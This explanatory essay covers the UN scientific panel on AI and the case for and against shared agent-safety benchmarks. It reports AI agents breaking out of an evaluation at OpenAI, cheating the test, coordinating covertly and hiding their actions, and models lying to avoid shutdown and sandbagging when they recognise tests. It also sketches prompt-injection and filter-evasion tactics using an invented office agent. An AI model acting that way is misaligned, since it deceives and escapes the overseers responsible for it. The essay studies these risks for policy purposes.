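# A UN scientific panel for measuring AI, and the role of shared safety benchmarks

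## How the UN panel on AI came about, and what measuring AI means

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is a group of 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and societal effects of artificial intelligence. Each year it presents a report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups that the General Assembly set up in the same resolution as the panel. The panel's members review published studies but do not test AI systems themselves. People disagree about whether they should, or whether the UN should at least endorse common tests that others run. The disagreement is sharpest over AI agents, which carry out tasks for users instead of only answering questions.

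### From an advisory body to a standing panel

The idea for the panel came from a temporary group of outside experts, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023 to consider international AI governance. Eleven months later, the group published *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It criticized, among other things, unequal representation in AI governance. Seven countries, all wealthy, had joined all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries had joined none. Its first recommendation was an independent scientific panel, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one precedent. The panel would issue an annual report, quarterly digests, and extra reports when new risks appeared. The group also recommended a policy dialogue twice a year.

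Governments took up both ideas almost at once. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. In it, the Assembly decided to create a panel and a dialogue but left the details for later.

The details took most of a year. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, formerly the advisory body's research lead, calls it arduous in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. Diplomats began consultations in January 2025 and worked through at least four drafts. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the negotiators added an explicit restriction to non-military AI in the draft of 24 June. The next draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*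 (2025) of 17 July, extended the restriction from the resolution to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The final text kept that wording, so autonomous weapons are outside the panel's remit.

The General Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 26 August 2025. An open call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. Guterres announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026.

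The consensus had ended by the time the General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February. The United States, which considers the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The list of members passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing a possible conflict of interest.

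The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met online on 3 March and elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. It met in person for the first time in April, in Madrid. On 1 July it released its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, whose central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. The report is probably called preliminary because the members had first met less than four months earlier.

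The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later and ran on 6 and 7 July, with an hour of the programme set aside for the panel's presentation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has promised to publish its first comprehensive report that year.

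### What the resolution allows

The panel's legal basis is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a document of about three pages usually cited as resolution 79/325. The 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity and do not speak for their governments or employers. The current term ends on 11 February 2029. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.

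Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends candidates for their expertise in AI and related fields, with attention to balance in geography, gender and levels of technological development, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees cannot serve, but company employees can if they disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated and keep the disclosure up to date.

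The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Most work at universities or research institutes, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page also lists people who work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Some of those firms build the kinds of system that the panel assesses.

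The panel may produce one annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. The co-chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Members can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The panel has no regulatory power, and UN officials have no right to review or approve its findings.

The resolution describes the panel's work as "synthesizing and analysing existing research". If nobody has run a good test of some property of AI systems, the panel can point out the gap and devote a thematic brief to it, but it has no evident mandate to run the test itself. The resolution does not provide for a laboratory or any right of access to companies' models. The panel's secretariat must work "within existing resources and mandates", though states, companies and foundations may give money if the gifts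 are made public. The advisory body also proposed an exchange for AI standards that would have kept a register of ways to measure AI systems, but the resolution contains no counterpart to it.

The UN Panel now exists, with a mandate to assess research, so proposals from before August 2025 to create such a body are out of date. The proposals still open concern what the panel should measure, or have others measure for it. Fournier-Tombs offers a useful way to sort them, by who collects the data and who analyses it. In one arrangement, an observatory outside the panel, such as those of the OECD or UNESCO, would monitor AI risk country by country and give the panel its results. In another, national bodies would assess themselves and report to the UN. Fournier-Tombs writes about risk to countries rather than the behaviour of particular AI systems, but tests could be divided in the same way, with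 one body running them and another judging their value. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

### Testing an office agent

The vocabulary of measurement is easiest to learn from a small, invented example. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its bills. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools available to it. This agent can read the office mailbox, open attachments, look up suppliers, fill in the bank's payment form and send email. It has one standing rule, which is that it must not disclose the firm's bank details by email to anyone. The office manager types an instruction to pay a printing company's invoice for 1,240 euros. The mailbox contains the real invoice, but also a message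 from a fraudster who poses as the printing company and asks for the firm's account number, "to match your payment".

An *evaluation* is any systematic measurement of a property of an AI system. For example, an auditor might count the leaks in a month of the agent's outgoing mail. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which allows comparison between systems. A benchmark for this agent might use 200 staged invoices in a copy of the office where no real money moves, each with a fraudulent message nearby. The agent earns a point when it pays the right supplier the right sum exactly once, and it fails on safety if the account number appears in an outgoing email. An *agent safety benchmark* is a benchmark that scores whether an agent avoids harmful or unauthorised actions while it does its work. It also needs to score whether the agent completes the task, because an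 agent that never opens the mailbox would leak nothing but do no useful work.

The model at the core of an agent only produces text, and other software turns that text into payments and emails. During a test, the software around the model is called the *harness*, and it consists of the tools, memory, instructions and limits. Small changes to the harness can greatly change the result, even when the model stays the same. If the tester leaves out the email tool, the leak rate drops to zero. If the tester allows only ten steps per task, the agent may run out before it reaches the fraudster's message. If the harness repeats the rule about bank details before every action, the leak rate may well fall. A leak rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and two laboratories that publish different figures for the same model may both have tested it correctly.

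*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated tests, or different testers, give the same result. Chance is one obstacle to it, since the same agent given the same fraudulent invoice may leak the account number on one attempt and not on the next. If the agent leaks with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a true leak rate of 5% and only 20 attempts, that chance is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so more than a third of testers would report no leaks. Larger samples help, but even 200 attempts without a leak are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or up to about 150 leaks across 10,000 fraudulent messages.

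One way to check reliability is a *joint testing exercise*, in which institutes from several countries run the same tests and compare their methods and results. If one institute finds a leak rate of 2% and another finds 9%, they can compare their harnesses and scoring line by line to find the cause.

*Validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, and repeating a test does not make it more valid. If the scoring program searches outgoing emails for the digits of the account number, for example, it will pass an agent that leaks a whole bank statement by attaching it as a scanned image. It will do so every time, in every country, so the benchmark is perfectly reliable but doesn't measure whether the agent leaks the information. Validity also suffers if the staged messages all come from crude fraudsters while the real office receives messages from careful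 ones. The score is then accurate for the staged office, but the manager learns little from it about her own.

A benchmark can also stop being informative through saturation or evaluation awareness. *Saturation* occurs when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. If every new agent avoids all 200 traps, the manager cannot use the results to choose between them, and she still does not know how they would cope with a harder trap. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. For example, the supplier in the staged invoice may have an obviously fictional address, or the bank balance may be a suspiciously round number. If the agent notices such clues and behaves differently because of them, the firm cannot use the test to learn how the agent behaves in ordinary work.

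### Can it, does it, and do the safeguards hold?

The phrase "testing whether an AI is safe" covers at least three questions, each of which needs its own kind of test.

Some tests measure capability, or what a system can do. The tester gives the agent good tools and clear instructions and tries to get the best performance out of it. For example, the tester might check whether the agent can find the right invoice among forty attachments and pay it. For a safety test, the tester might order the agent to smuggle the account number past the firm's email filter and see whether it succeeds. If the agent fails, that is only weak reassurance, because a more patient tester might have got it to perform better.

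Tests of propensity measure what a system tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. The tester gives the system an ordinary instruction and an ordinary rule, varies the circumstances, and counts how often the system breaks the rule. For example, a supplier might threaten a late fee, or the deadline might be ten minutes away and a fraudster's request might look like the quickest way to meet it. The result depends heavily on which circumstances the tester thought to include.

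In a safeguard test, the tester assumes that something will go wrong and checks whether the barriers around the agent hold. The firm may have a filter that blocks account numbers in outgoing email, a requirement that a human approve payments above 1,000 euros, and an alarm on unusual activity. The tester attacks all of these, for instance by getting the agent to spell out an account number in words or by hiding instructions in white text in the invoice. The test covers the whole arrangement, of which the model is only one part.

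A good result on one kind of test can hide a bad result on another. Suppose the office agent isn't capable enough to open the folder with the bank details. It will pass any test of its propensity to leak them. If the vendor then ships a more capable model with the same propensity, the leaks will begin.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, on 21 September. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what its users intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that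 allows it. All three were present in this case. They match the three kinds of test fairly closely. Propensity tests check for the misaligned goal, capability tests for the ability to pursue it, and safeguard tests for an environment that allows it.

The brief also gives a reason not to treat capability scores as a measure of safety. In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel's members distinguish mistakes caused by a lack of competence, which better training can often reduce, from actions that consistently serve a goal the user never wanted. Better planning does not fix the second problem and can make it worse. They say the agents at OpenAI were pursuing such a goal, which was to cheat on the evaluation. This makes it hard to settle the safety of agents with a benchmark, since the agents set out to subvert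 the test itself. The members also found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, which a benchmark that scored only the model's answers would have missed because they belong to the system around the model.

### Where the proposals part

There are five main views on the UN's role. Some people think the UN Panel should keep to its mandate by assessing research and not running tests. Others are less concerned about tests than about the panel's design, because they think its independence and working methods will determine whether anyone believes it. A third group would leave building tests to national technical institutes. A fourth, more ambitious group wants the UN to back common assessments of AI systems and some form of oversight. A fifth group, which includes the United States government, thinks the UN should have no role.

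Some of this disagreement is political, and evidence will not settle it. But much of it depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether benchmarks can measure the safety of AI agents at all. If a leak rate from 200 staged invoices is a poor guide to leaks in a real office, a UN endorsement would mainly give a misleading number more authority. The second is who can run the tests. If only a few companies and a few rich states have the necessary access, computing power and staff, a common benchmark would leave most governments relying on results they cannot check.

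## The view that the panel should assess research and run no tests

At the launch of the UN Panel's preliminary report, a reporter from Al Jazeera English asked the co-chairs why they had not recommended an international body to examine new AI models before release. Yoshua Bengio replied that the panel does not make recommendations. Maria Ressa conceded that this might sound like a cop-out, but said it was why the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the UN transcript of the briefing. Governments that disagree about whether or how to regulate AI may still accept a common description of what AI systems can do, as long as its writers don't also tell them how to respond.

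Bengio's version of the argument was more philosophical. Evidence concerns what is true, while policy also depends on what people want, and he thinks mixing the two distorts the truth. His example was the political wrangling over the executive summary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). People who had seen that process advised the AI panel to keep science and policy apart, so the UN left the political task to the Global Dialogue. The panel gives its assessments to all member states at the same time, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents as a way for countries at every level of technological development to take part in the debate.

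A reporter from AFP objected that the IPCC had also begun by describing the science, that this had not worked, and that many of its experts had since turned to recommendations. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to find agreement on policy, and that panel members remain free to argue for policies as individuals, as he and Ressa both do. This answer is reasonable, but such advocacy makes it somewhat harder to keep the panel's science separate from policy, because a government that dislikes Bengio's views will probably remember them when it reads his panel's report.

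The reporters asked the co-chairs about recommendations rather than tests, but most of the co-chairs' reasoning applies to both. Testers must decide which companies' models to examine, which harms to look for and what score counts as a failure, and each decision will suit some governments better than others. If the UN published a poor score for a leading American or Chinese model, that country's government would probably attack the test. Running tests would also give the panel a stake in the results. A review body exists largely to tell governments about problems such as a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, and members would find that awkward if they had spent a year building the benchmark.

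The current design has already kept members from rival countries together. The United States voted against the appointments, but the panel includes two Americans, two Chinese members and a Russian, and the preliminary report was published in the name of all 40 members.

### How 40 people agreed on a text

The members wrote the report in about a month and a half, using data that ran through May. Ressa described them as physicists, doctors, economists and computer scientists, plus a philosopher and a journalist, most of whom had never worked together. The text does not represent the views of the United Nations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes it as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. (The disclaimer calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where the members presumably meant "unanimous".)

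Ressa told reporters that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so what remained was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that this caution was deliberate. It makes the alarming findings more believable, because they survived objections from people with very different backgrounds. But a risk that only a minority of members take seriously may be left out or weakened, and readers have no way to tell. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, and its report does this well for the economy, with forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. The report contains little comparable detail about who disagrees, and why, on whether people can keep control of AI systems.

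The report covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

This breadth is an argument against having the panel run tests. Much of what the members assess cannot be measured by testing an AI system. For example, one study they discuss found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. The members suggest that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. Only labour economists can investigate that, and a UN benchmark for AI agents would not help them.

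The members nevertheless give AI agents their own section and call them a "governance step change". On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. In another study, attackers got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents and code that the agents read. The members also write that a popular safeguard, having a person check an agent's work, does not guarantee better results, even if the person checks after each step. They would rather assign people to decisions that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or results that no program can check.

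The section on governance is the most relevant to common tests. The members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary promises by companies, and found that few include a way to measure whether they work. Some have no measurement tools, and others track only inputs. The members write that evaluators must examine the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not only the model. In a box about open-source AI, they write that bodies like the United Nations can play a critical role in coordinating global standards, and they mention a need for "harmonized safety benchmarks".

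People who want the UN to endorse common tests can fairly quote that passage, but it gives them only limited support. It is one sentence about open-source models, and it refers to coordination without suggesting that the panel should design or run anything. It does show that the distinction between describing and prescribing is less clear in the text than it sounded at the press conference, because saying what evaluators "must" examine is advice.

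The report ends by listing areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, the malicious use of biology and chemistry by private groups, environmental costs, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and effects on individuals and societies. The list leaves out tests of agent safety, even though the members say elsewhere in the report that methods for assessing agents are underdeveloped. The omission may mean little, because the list gives only examples. But a panel without a laboratory can encourage new tests mainly by naming gaps, and this was an obvious one.

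### Six obstacles to measurement

The members do set out the difficulties of testing in an earlier section, where they describe six.

Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else. They design most of the methods for evaluating safety, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Pharmaceutical companies and aircraft makers face standardised, independent assessment, but the members write that assurance of safety in AI depends largely on "developer goodwill". Some developers now restrict models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves, and nobody outside verifies it.

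The second obstacle is memorisation. If a model's training data included a test's questions and answers, a high score may reflect memorisation rather than skill. Researchers increasingly keep their test questions private for this reason. Private questions would be awkward for an international benchmark, because a government that cannot see them has to trust whoever keeps them.

Many tests have also become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models now answer around 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Diplomats needed almost a year to agree on the panel's terms of reference. If they took as long to agree on a benchmark, much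 of its useful life could be over before anyone used it.

Deception is a more fundamental difficulty. The members define a deceptive system as one that systematically misleads people or other agents about what it knows, plans or can do. In laboratory studies, models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. A tester cannot accept such a system's answers about itself without checking them.

Evaluation awareness makes deception harder to catch. A model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities could deliberately do badly on it, either on someone's instructions or by its own choice. Suppose the invented office agent from the previous section leaks the firm's bank details to 10% of real fraudsters, but recognises 60% of the staged messages as fakes and never leaks in those cases. The test will then show a leak rate of only 4%. Adding more staged messages will make that estimate more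 precise, but won't bring it closer to 10%.

The last obstacle is that agents are hard to test. They use tools and work for long periods without direct supervision, and researchers have few good methods for judging how independently an agent can act or how it affects its surroundings. Several agents together can also fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's test environment this summer coordinated across separate test runs through an internal software tool not designed for communication between agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the benefit of the group. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this coordination.

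The six obstacles partly support the case for a panel that only reviews research. A UN laboratory would face all of them. Its staff would need developers' permission to study closed models, and agents might recognise its tests as easily as anyone else's. A review body can warn governments about these problems without claiming to have solved them. But someone still has to remove the obstacles, and reviewing the literature does not do that.

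### Three remedies and what they require

The members describe three ways researchers are responding. One is to replace fixed questions with execution-based tests, in which the system carries out a task in a working environment and the tester checks what it did. The environment can change between runs, so memorised answers help a model less, and designers can make the tests harder as systems improve. These tests also suit agents better than quizzes do. But they cost more to build, and the members note that few organisations have invested enough to create them.

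Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside a model. Some read its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. This works only if the written reasoning is legible and matches the process that produced the answer. Others train a second program, called a classifier, on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally, to predict, for instance, whether the model is being honest. Of the three responses, interpretability addresses deception most directly, because it doesn't take the model's answers on trust. But outsiders need access to a model's internals to use a classifier, and only the developer can grant that for a closed model.

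Researchers can also measure a system after its release, using anonymised usage data, incident reports and users' own accounts of outcomes. This makes it easier to detect a model that behaves well only when it registers signs of a test, because real users are not testing it. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and both the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain incident databases. These methods are still immature. Developers have no common standard for analysing usage data while protecting privacy, and once they release a model for anyone to download, they can no longer see what people do with it.

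Interpretability and measurement after release would help with deception and evaluation awareness, but both rely heavily on data that developers control. They do not narrow the information gap between companies and everyone else, which is the first obstacle on the panel's list. Outsiders can build execution-based tests with less help from developers, if someone pays for them. The panel can at most explain to governments which of these methods lack funding or access.

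### An annual report in a fast-moving field

The obvious weakness of a yearly report is that AI can change a lot between editions. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, has been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows by a factor of between 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8 in a year. The panel's report also charts data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, in which the doubling time shortens from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. This raises yearly growth from a factor of about 3.5 to about 6.1.

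The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The data in the current report end in May 2026. If the trend holds, an agent that could handle a four-hour task in May 2026 will be able to handle one of 13 to 32 hours by May 2027.

These numbers come from software tasks, and progress elsewhere may be slower. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* omitted that restriction and reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months. An eightfold increase in how long agents can work also doesn't make a report eight times less useful. Benchmark scores go out of date within months, and the members call the RE-Bench results a floor because capabilities have improved since. But the finding that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most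 capable models will stay relevant much longer, and a government can act on it without knowing the latest scores.

Warnings probably stay valid longer than reassurances. If agents violated their instructions in 2026, governments have reason to worry about more capable agents in 2027. But if the panel had found that agents which can work for four hours were safe, that would be weak evidence about agents which can work for 32. The panel uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the broader problem that governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act on it.

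The panel answers the speed objection with thematic briefs, which it can issue at any time. In July, its members named several possible subjects, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and the use of AI in courts and financial markets. The first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September, was instead about the breach of Hugging Face. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the breach to between May and July, so the brief appeared around two months after it ended. At the rates the panel cites, task length grows by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 in two months.

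In the brief, members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. They distinguish what happened this summer from what might happen with more capable agents. They do not predict a severe loss of control, but they do not treat uncertainty about it as evidence that people will stay in control. According to the panel's accompanying press release, the immediate lesson is that the people responsible overlooked basic cybersecurity. The members' deeper worry is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

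The division of labour between scientists and governments also worked roughly as its designers intended. On the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, and dpa-AFX reports that they pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body. The panel itself had not called for one. The timing alone doesn't establish whether the brief influenced the declaration.

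The panel wrote quickly. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the preliminary report contains mistakes that a slower process would probably have caught. In the executive summary, the members compare jobs in 2018 with those in 1945 without naming a country, but their chapter on the economy gives the earlier year as 1940 and limits the comparison to the United States. They also report a "1,000% surge" in the monthly number of security fixes for the Firefox browser, from 20 or 30 to 423, which is a rise of at least 1,300%. These errors are small and neither changes a conclusion, but they matter mainly because a panel that cannot regulate or test has little to offer governments except its accuracy.

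On balance, the briefs answer much of the objection that the panel is too slow. One brief shows that the members can drop their plans and respond within weeks when something important happens, though it does not prove that the panel can keep up with a steady stream of incidents. The members could respond to this breach because OpenAI had disclosed it in July, as Common Dreams notes. If a company kept a similar incident secret, the panel would have nothing to assess.

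### When companies supply the evidence

Dependence on developers is a more serious problem for the panel than speed. By the panel's figures, private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, and the companies that build a system are often the only ones able to study it closely. The report's references reflect this dependence. The members cite the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind when they discuss developers' risk thresholds. They cite a paper by Anthropic about its own system when they discuss how to study people's use of AI without violating their privacy. In a box on cybersecurity, they describe how AI models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Their sources include Anthropic's announcement of its own project.

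The members also cite independent sources. For the Firefox figures, they cite engineers at Mozilla, which makes the browser. These engineers had to fix the bugs, so they had good reason to check that the bugs were real. Some other sources are less independent than they appear. For the claim that safety depends on developers' goodwill, the members cite the International AI Safety Report, a separate expert review whose first author is Bengio, so a government that reads both documents does not get two fully independent opinions.

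The panel can use evidence of this kind to establish that some failures happen. One well-documented breach is enough to show that agents can escape a test environment and conceal what they are doing, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a story in which its own agents did so. It is much harder to establish how often agents behave this way, because an outsider would need to know how many similar test runs ended without trouble, and only the company has complete records.

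Favourable results deserve the most suspicion. If a developer reports that its tests found no dangerous behaviour, the model may be safe, but the tests may also have been weak, or the developer may have left out unfavourable results. Unfavourable results are usually more credible, but they can also serve as advertising, as when a company announces that its model is alarmingly good at finding software flaws.

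A panel that runs no tests can support a warning much better than an assurance of safety. It can tell governments that agents have violated instructions and that nobody can guarantee they won't do so again. But a health ministry that wants to know which of two agents is less likely to leak patient records can't get an answer from the panel unless somebody independent has already tested both.

The co-chairs do not really dispute this. At the July briefing, Bengio called for more investment in research outside the leading companies and noted that most of the money in AI is in private hands. Ressa asked for independent evaluators to have access to AI systems, and for countries other than the few that build these systems to be able to measure them. Wanting others to do more testing is a coherent position, but it makes the panel's usefulness depend on laboratories it does not run and cannot fund.

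The panel could do somewhat more within its current mandate. Its members wrote in July that they were ready to take on new tasks set by member states. Governments could ask them for a thematic brief on how to test agents. The brief would compare existing benchmarks, identify the properties that nobody measures well and describe the access that independent testers would need. It would still only analyse existing research, and it would give the people who build tests a clearer idea of what to build.

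## The view that the panel's credibility depends on its design

A government would have little use for a thematic brief on how to test AI agents if it distrusted the people who wrote it. Some commentators therefore care less about what the panel measures than about who picks its members, who can change their text and who pays for their meetings. Their arguments also apply to any body that might put the UN's name on a benchmark, because governments won't let a leak rate settle a dispute if they suspect that politics or commerce influenced it.

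Scientists and governments want different things from such a body. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, describes the conflict in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments regard a scientific body as legitimate when it responds to their priorities and includes countries like theirs, while outsiders find it credible when its members can publish evidence that governments dislike. Too much government involvement therefore damages the science, but governments left out of the process may see no reason to use the results.

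Delegates were already making different demands of the panel when the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the United Kingdom called trust in the panel's independence and rigour essential to its legitimacy. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, or help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, as a core issue.

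### The climate panel as a model

Most designers start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how it works. Scientists in working groups review the peer-reviewed literature and write a long technical report. The IPCC also publishes a short summary for policymakers, which representatives of 195 governments must approve line by line. Governments also help choose the questions and comment on drafts, but Oweke notes that the scientists stay responsible for assessing the evidence.

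The IPCC decides by consensus, so in principle one delegation can hold up a sentence that everyone else accepts. Suppose the UN Panel worked the same way, and its members had written that AI agents "often" break safety instructions. One delegate might propose "sometimes", another might want to add "in laboratory tests", and the sentence would not be approved until nobody objected.

A government that has approved every line of a text can't easily disown it later. Pouget and colleagues say this political support is why IPCC findings are used directly in national and international policy. But a full IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and critics accuse the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Later bodies that tried something similar have not had the same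 influence.

The UN-backed body on biodiversity, IPBES, uses a looser process. Governments help to set the scope of each assessment and approve its summary, usually in less detail, and the assessments may draw on government reports and indigenous knowledge as well as journal articles. According to Pouget and colleagues, this flexibility has made IPBES's work somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy.

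Governments have a much smaller role in UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. They supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the final text. The General Assembly then acknowledges the reports in resolutions, which gives the reports some political standing. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee stays away from economic benefits and safety standards, and only 31 countries sit on it. The UN Panel is nevertheless closer to UNSCEAR than to the IPCC, and governments have even less say in it because the resolution gives them no right to comment on drafts.

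### Why AI is harder than climate

An assessment of AI on the IPCC's model would have difficulty obtaining and vetting evidence. Companies hold much of the best evidence, and researchers publish a lot of important work without peer review to get it out quickly. A panel that accepted only peer-reviewed studies would miss this work, but to include it, the panel would have to review it itself. Pouget and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that would collect data from companies, remove confidential details and pass the rest on to scientists. National AI safety institutes could play this role.

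AI also changes faster than the climate does. The UN Panel cites two doubling times for the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, and the longer is seven months. At that pace, a five-year assessment cycle would span more than eight doublings, so task length would grow by a factor of about 380 between one report and the next, if the trend lasted that long. Climate scientists rarely see their subject change this much while governments negotiate the wording of a report.

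Climate scientists also agree on many of the quantities they need to track, such as average temperature, and can compare them across decades. AI has few such indicators. In The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs notes that one database of AI risks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has grown to 1,600 entries. She wants the panel to assess risk by a method it can repeat each year, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a policy has worked. She finds four models in the UN's past practice. In the first, countries assess themselves, as they do for epidemics and nuclear safety. In the second, UN bodies assess individual countries, as they do for food insecurity, where a country that crosses a set level can trigger intervention. In the third, they assess risks to the whole world, which is how she describes the IPCC. In the fourth, they only collect data and leave the analysis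 to each country.

Fournier-Tombs expects the panel to begin with global risks and advises it to add assessments of individual countries later. National bodies know local conditions, and their self-assessments cost the UN little. But their reports may arrive late or incomplete, and she warns that differences in method make the results hard to combine. A government also has a reason to grade itself generously, as does a company testing its own model.

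### The Oxford proposal

The most detailed design came from the University of Oxford in April 2025, while diplomats were still negotiating the resolution. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to give governments real influence without letting them write the report. They proposed a council of governments, a committee of experts and four working groups.

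The General Assembly would elect 40 governments to the council for three-year terms. Each region would get three or four seats, and the rest would be open to all, with an informal norm that the leading AI countries should have a place. Experts would apply through an open process. The UN's technology office would set the criteria and prepare a list, and the council would approve the list.

The committee's 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report, drawing on four working groups of 15 to 20 people each. The groups would cover capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Together, the committee and groups would have up to 100 people, compared with the 40 who wrote the preliminary report. The groups would publish findings every six months and extra reports on urgent issues. The authors would include every credible position on disputed points. Council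 members would have no part in the writing.

Governments would become involved at the end. The experts' text would be the default, and the 40-member council would try to adopt it by consensus but could do so with a two-thirds majority. That would take 27 votes if everyone voted, so 14 governments could block the report. Any government on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text would require the same two-thirds majority. A delegate who wanted "sometimes" instead of "often" would therefore have to persuade 26 others or settle for a footnote.

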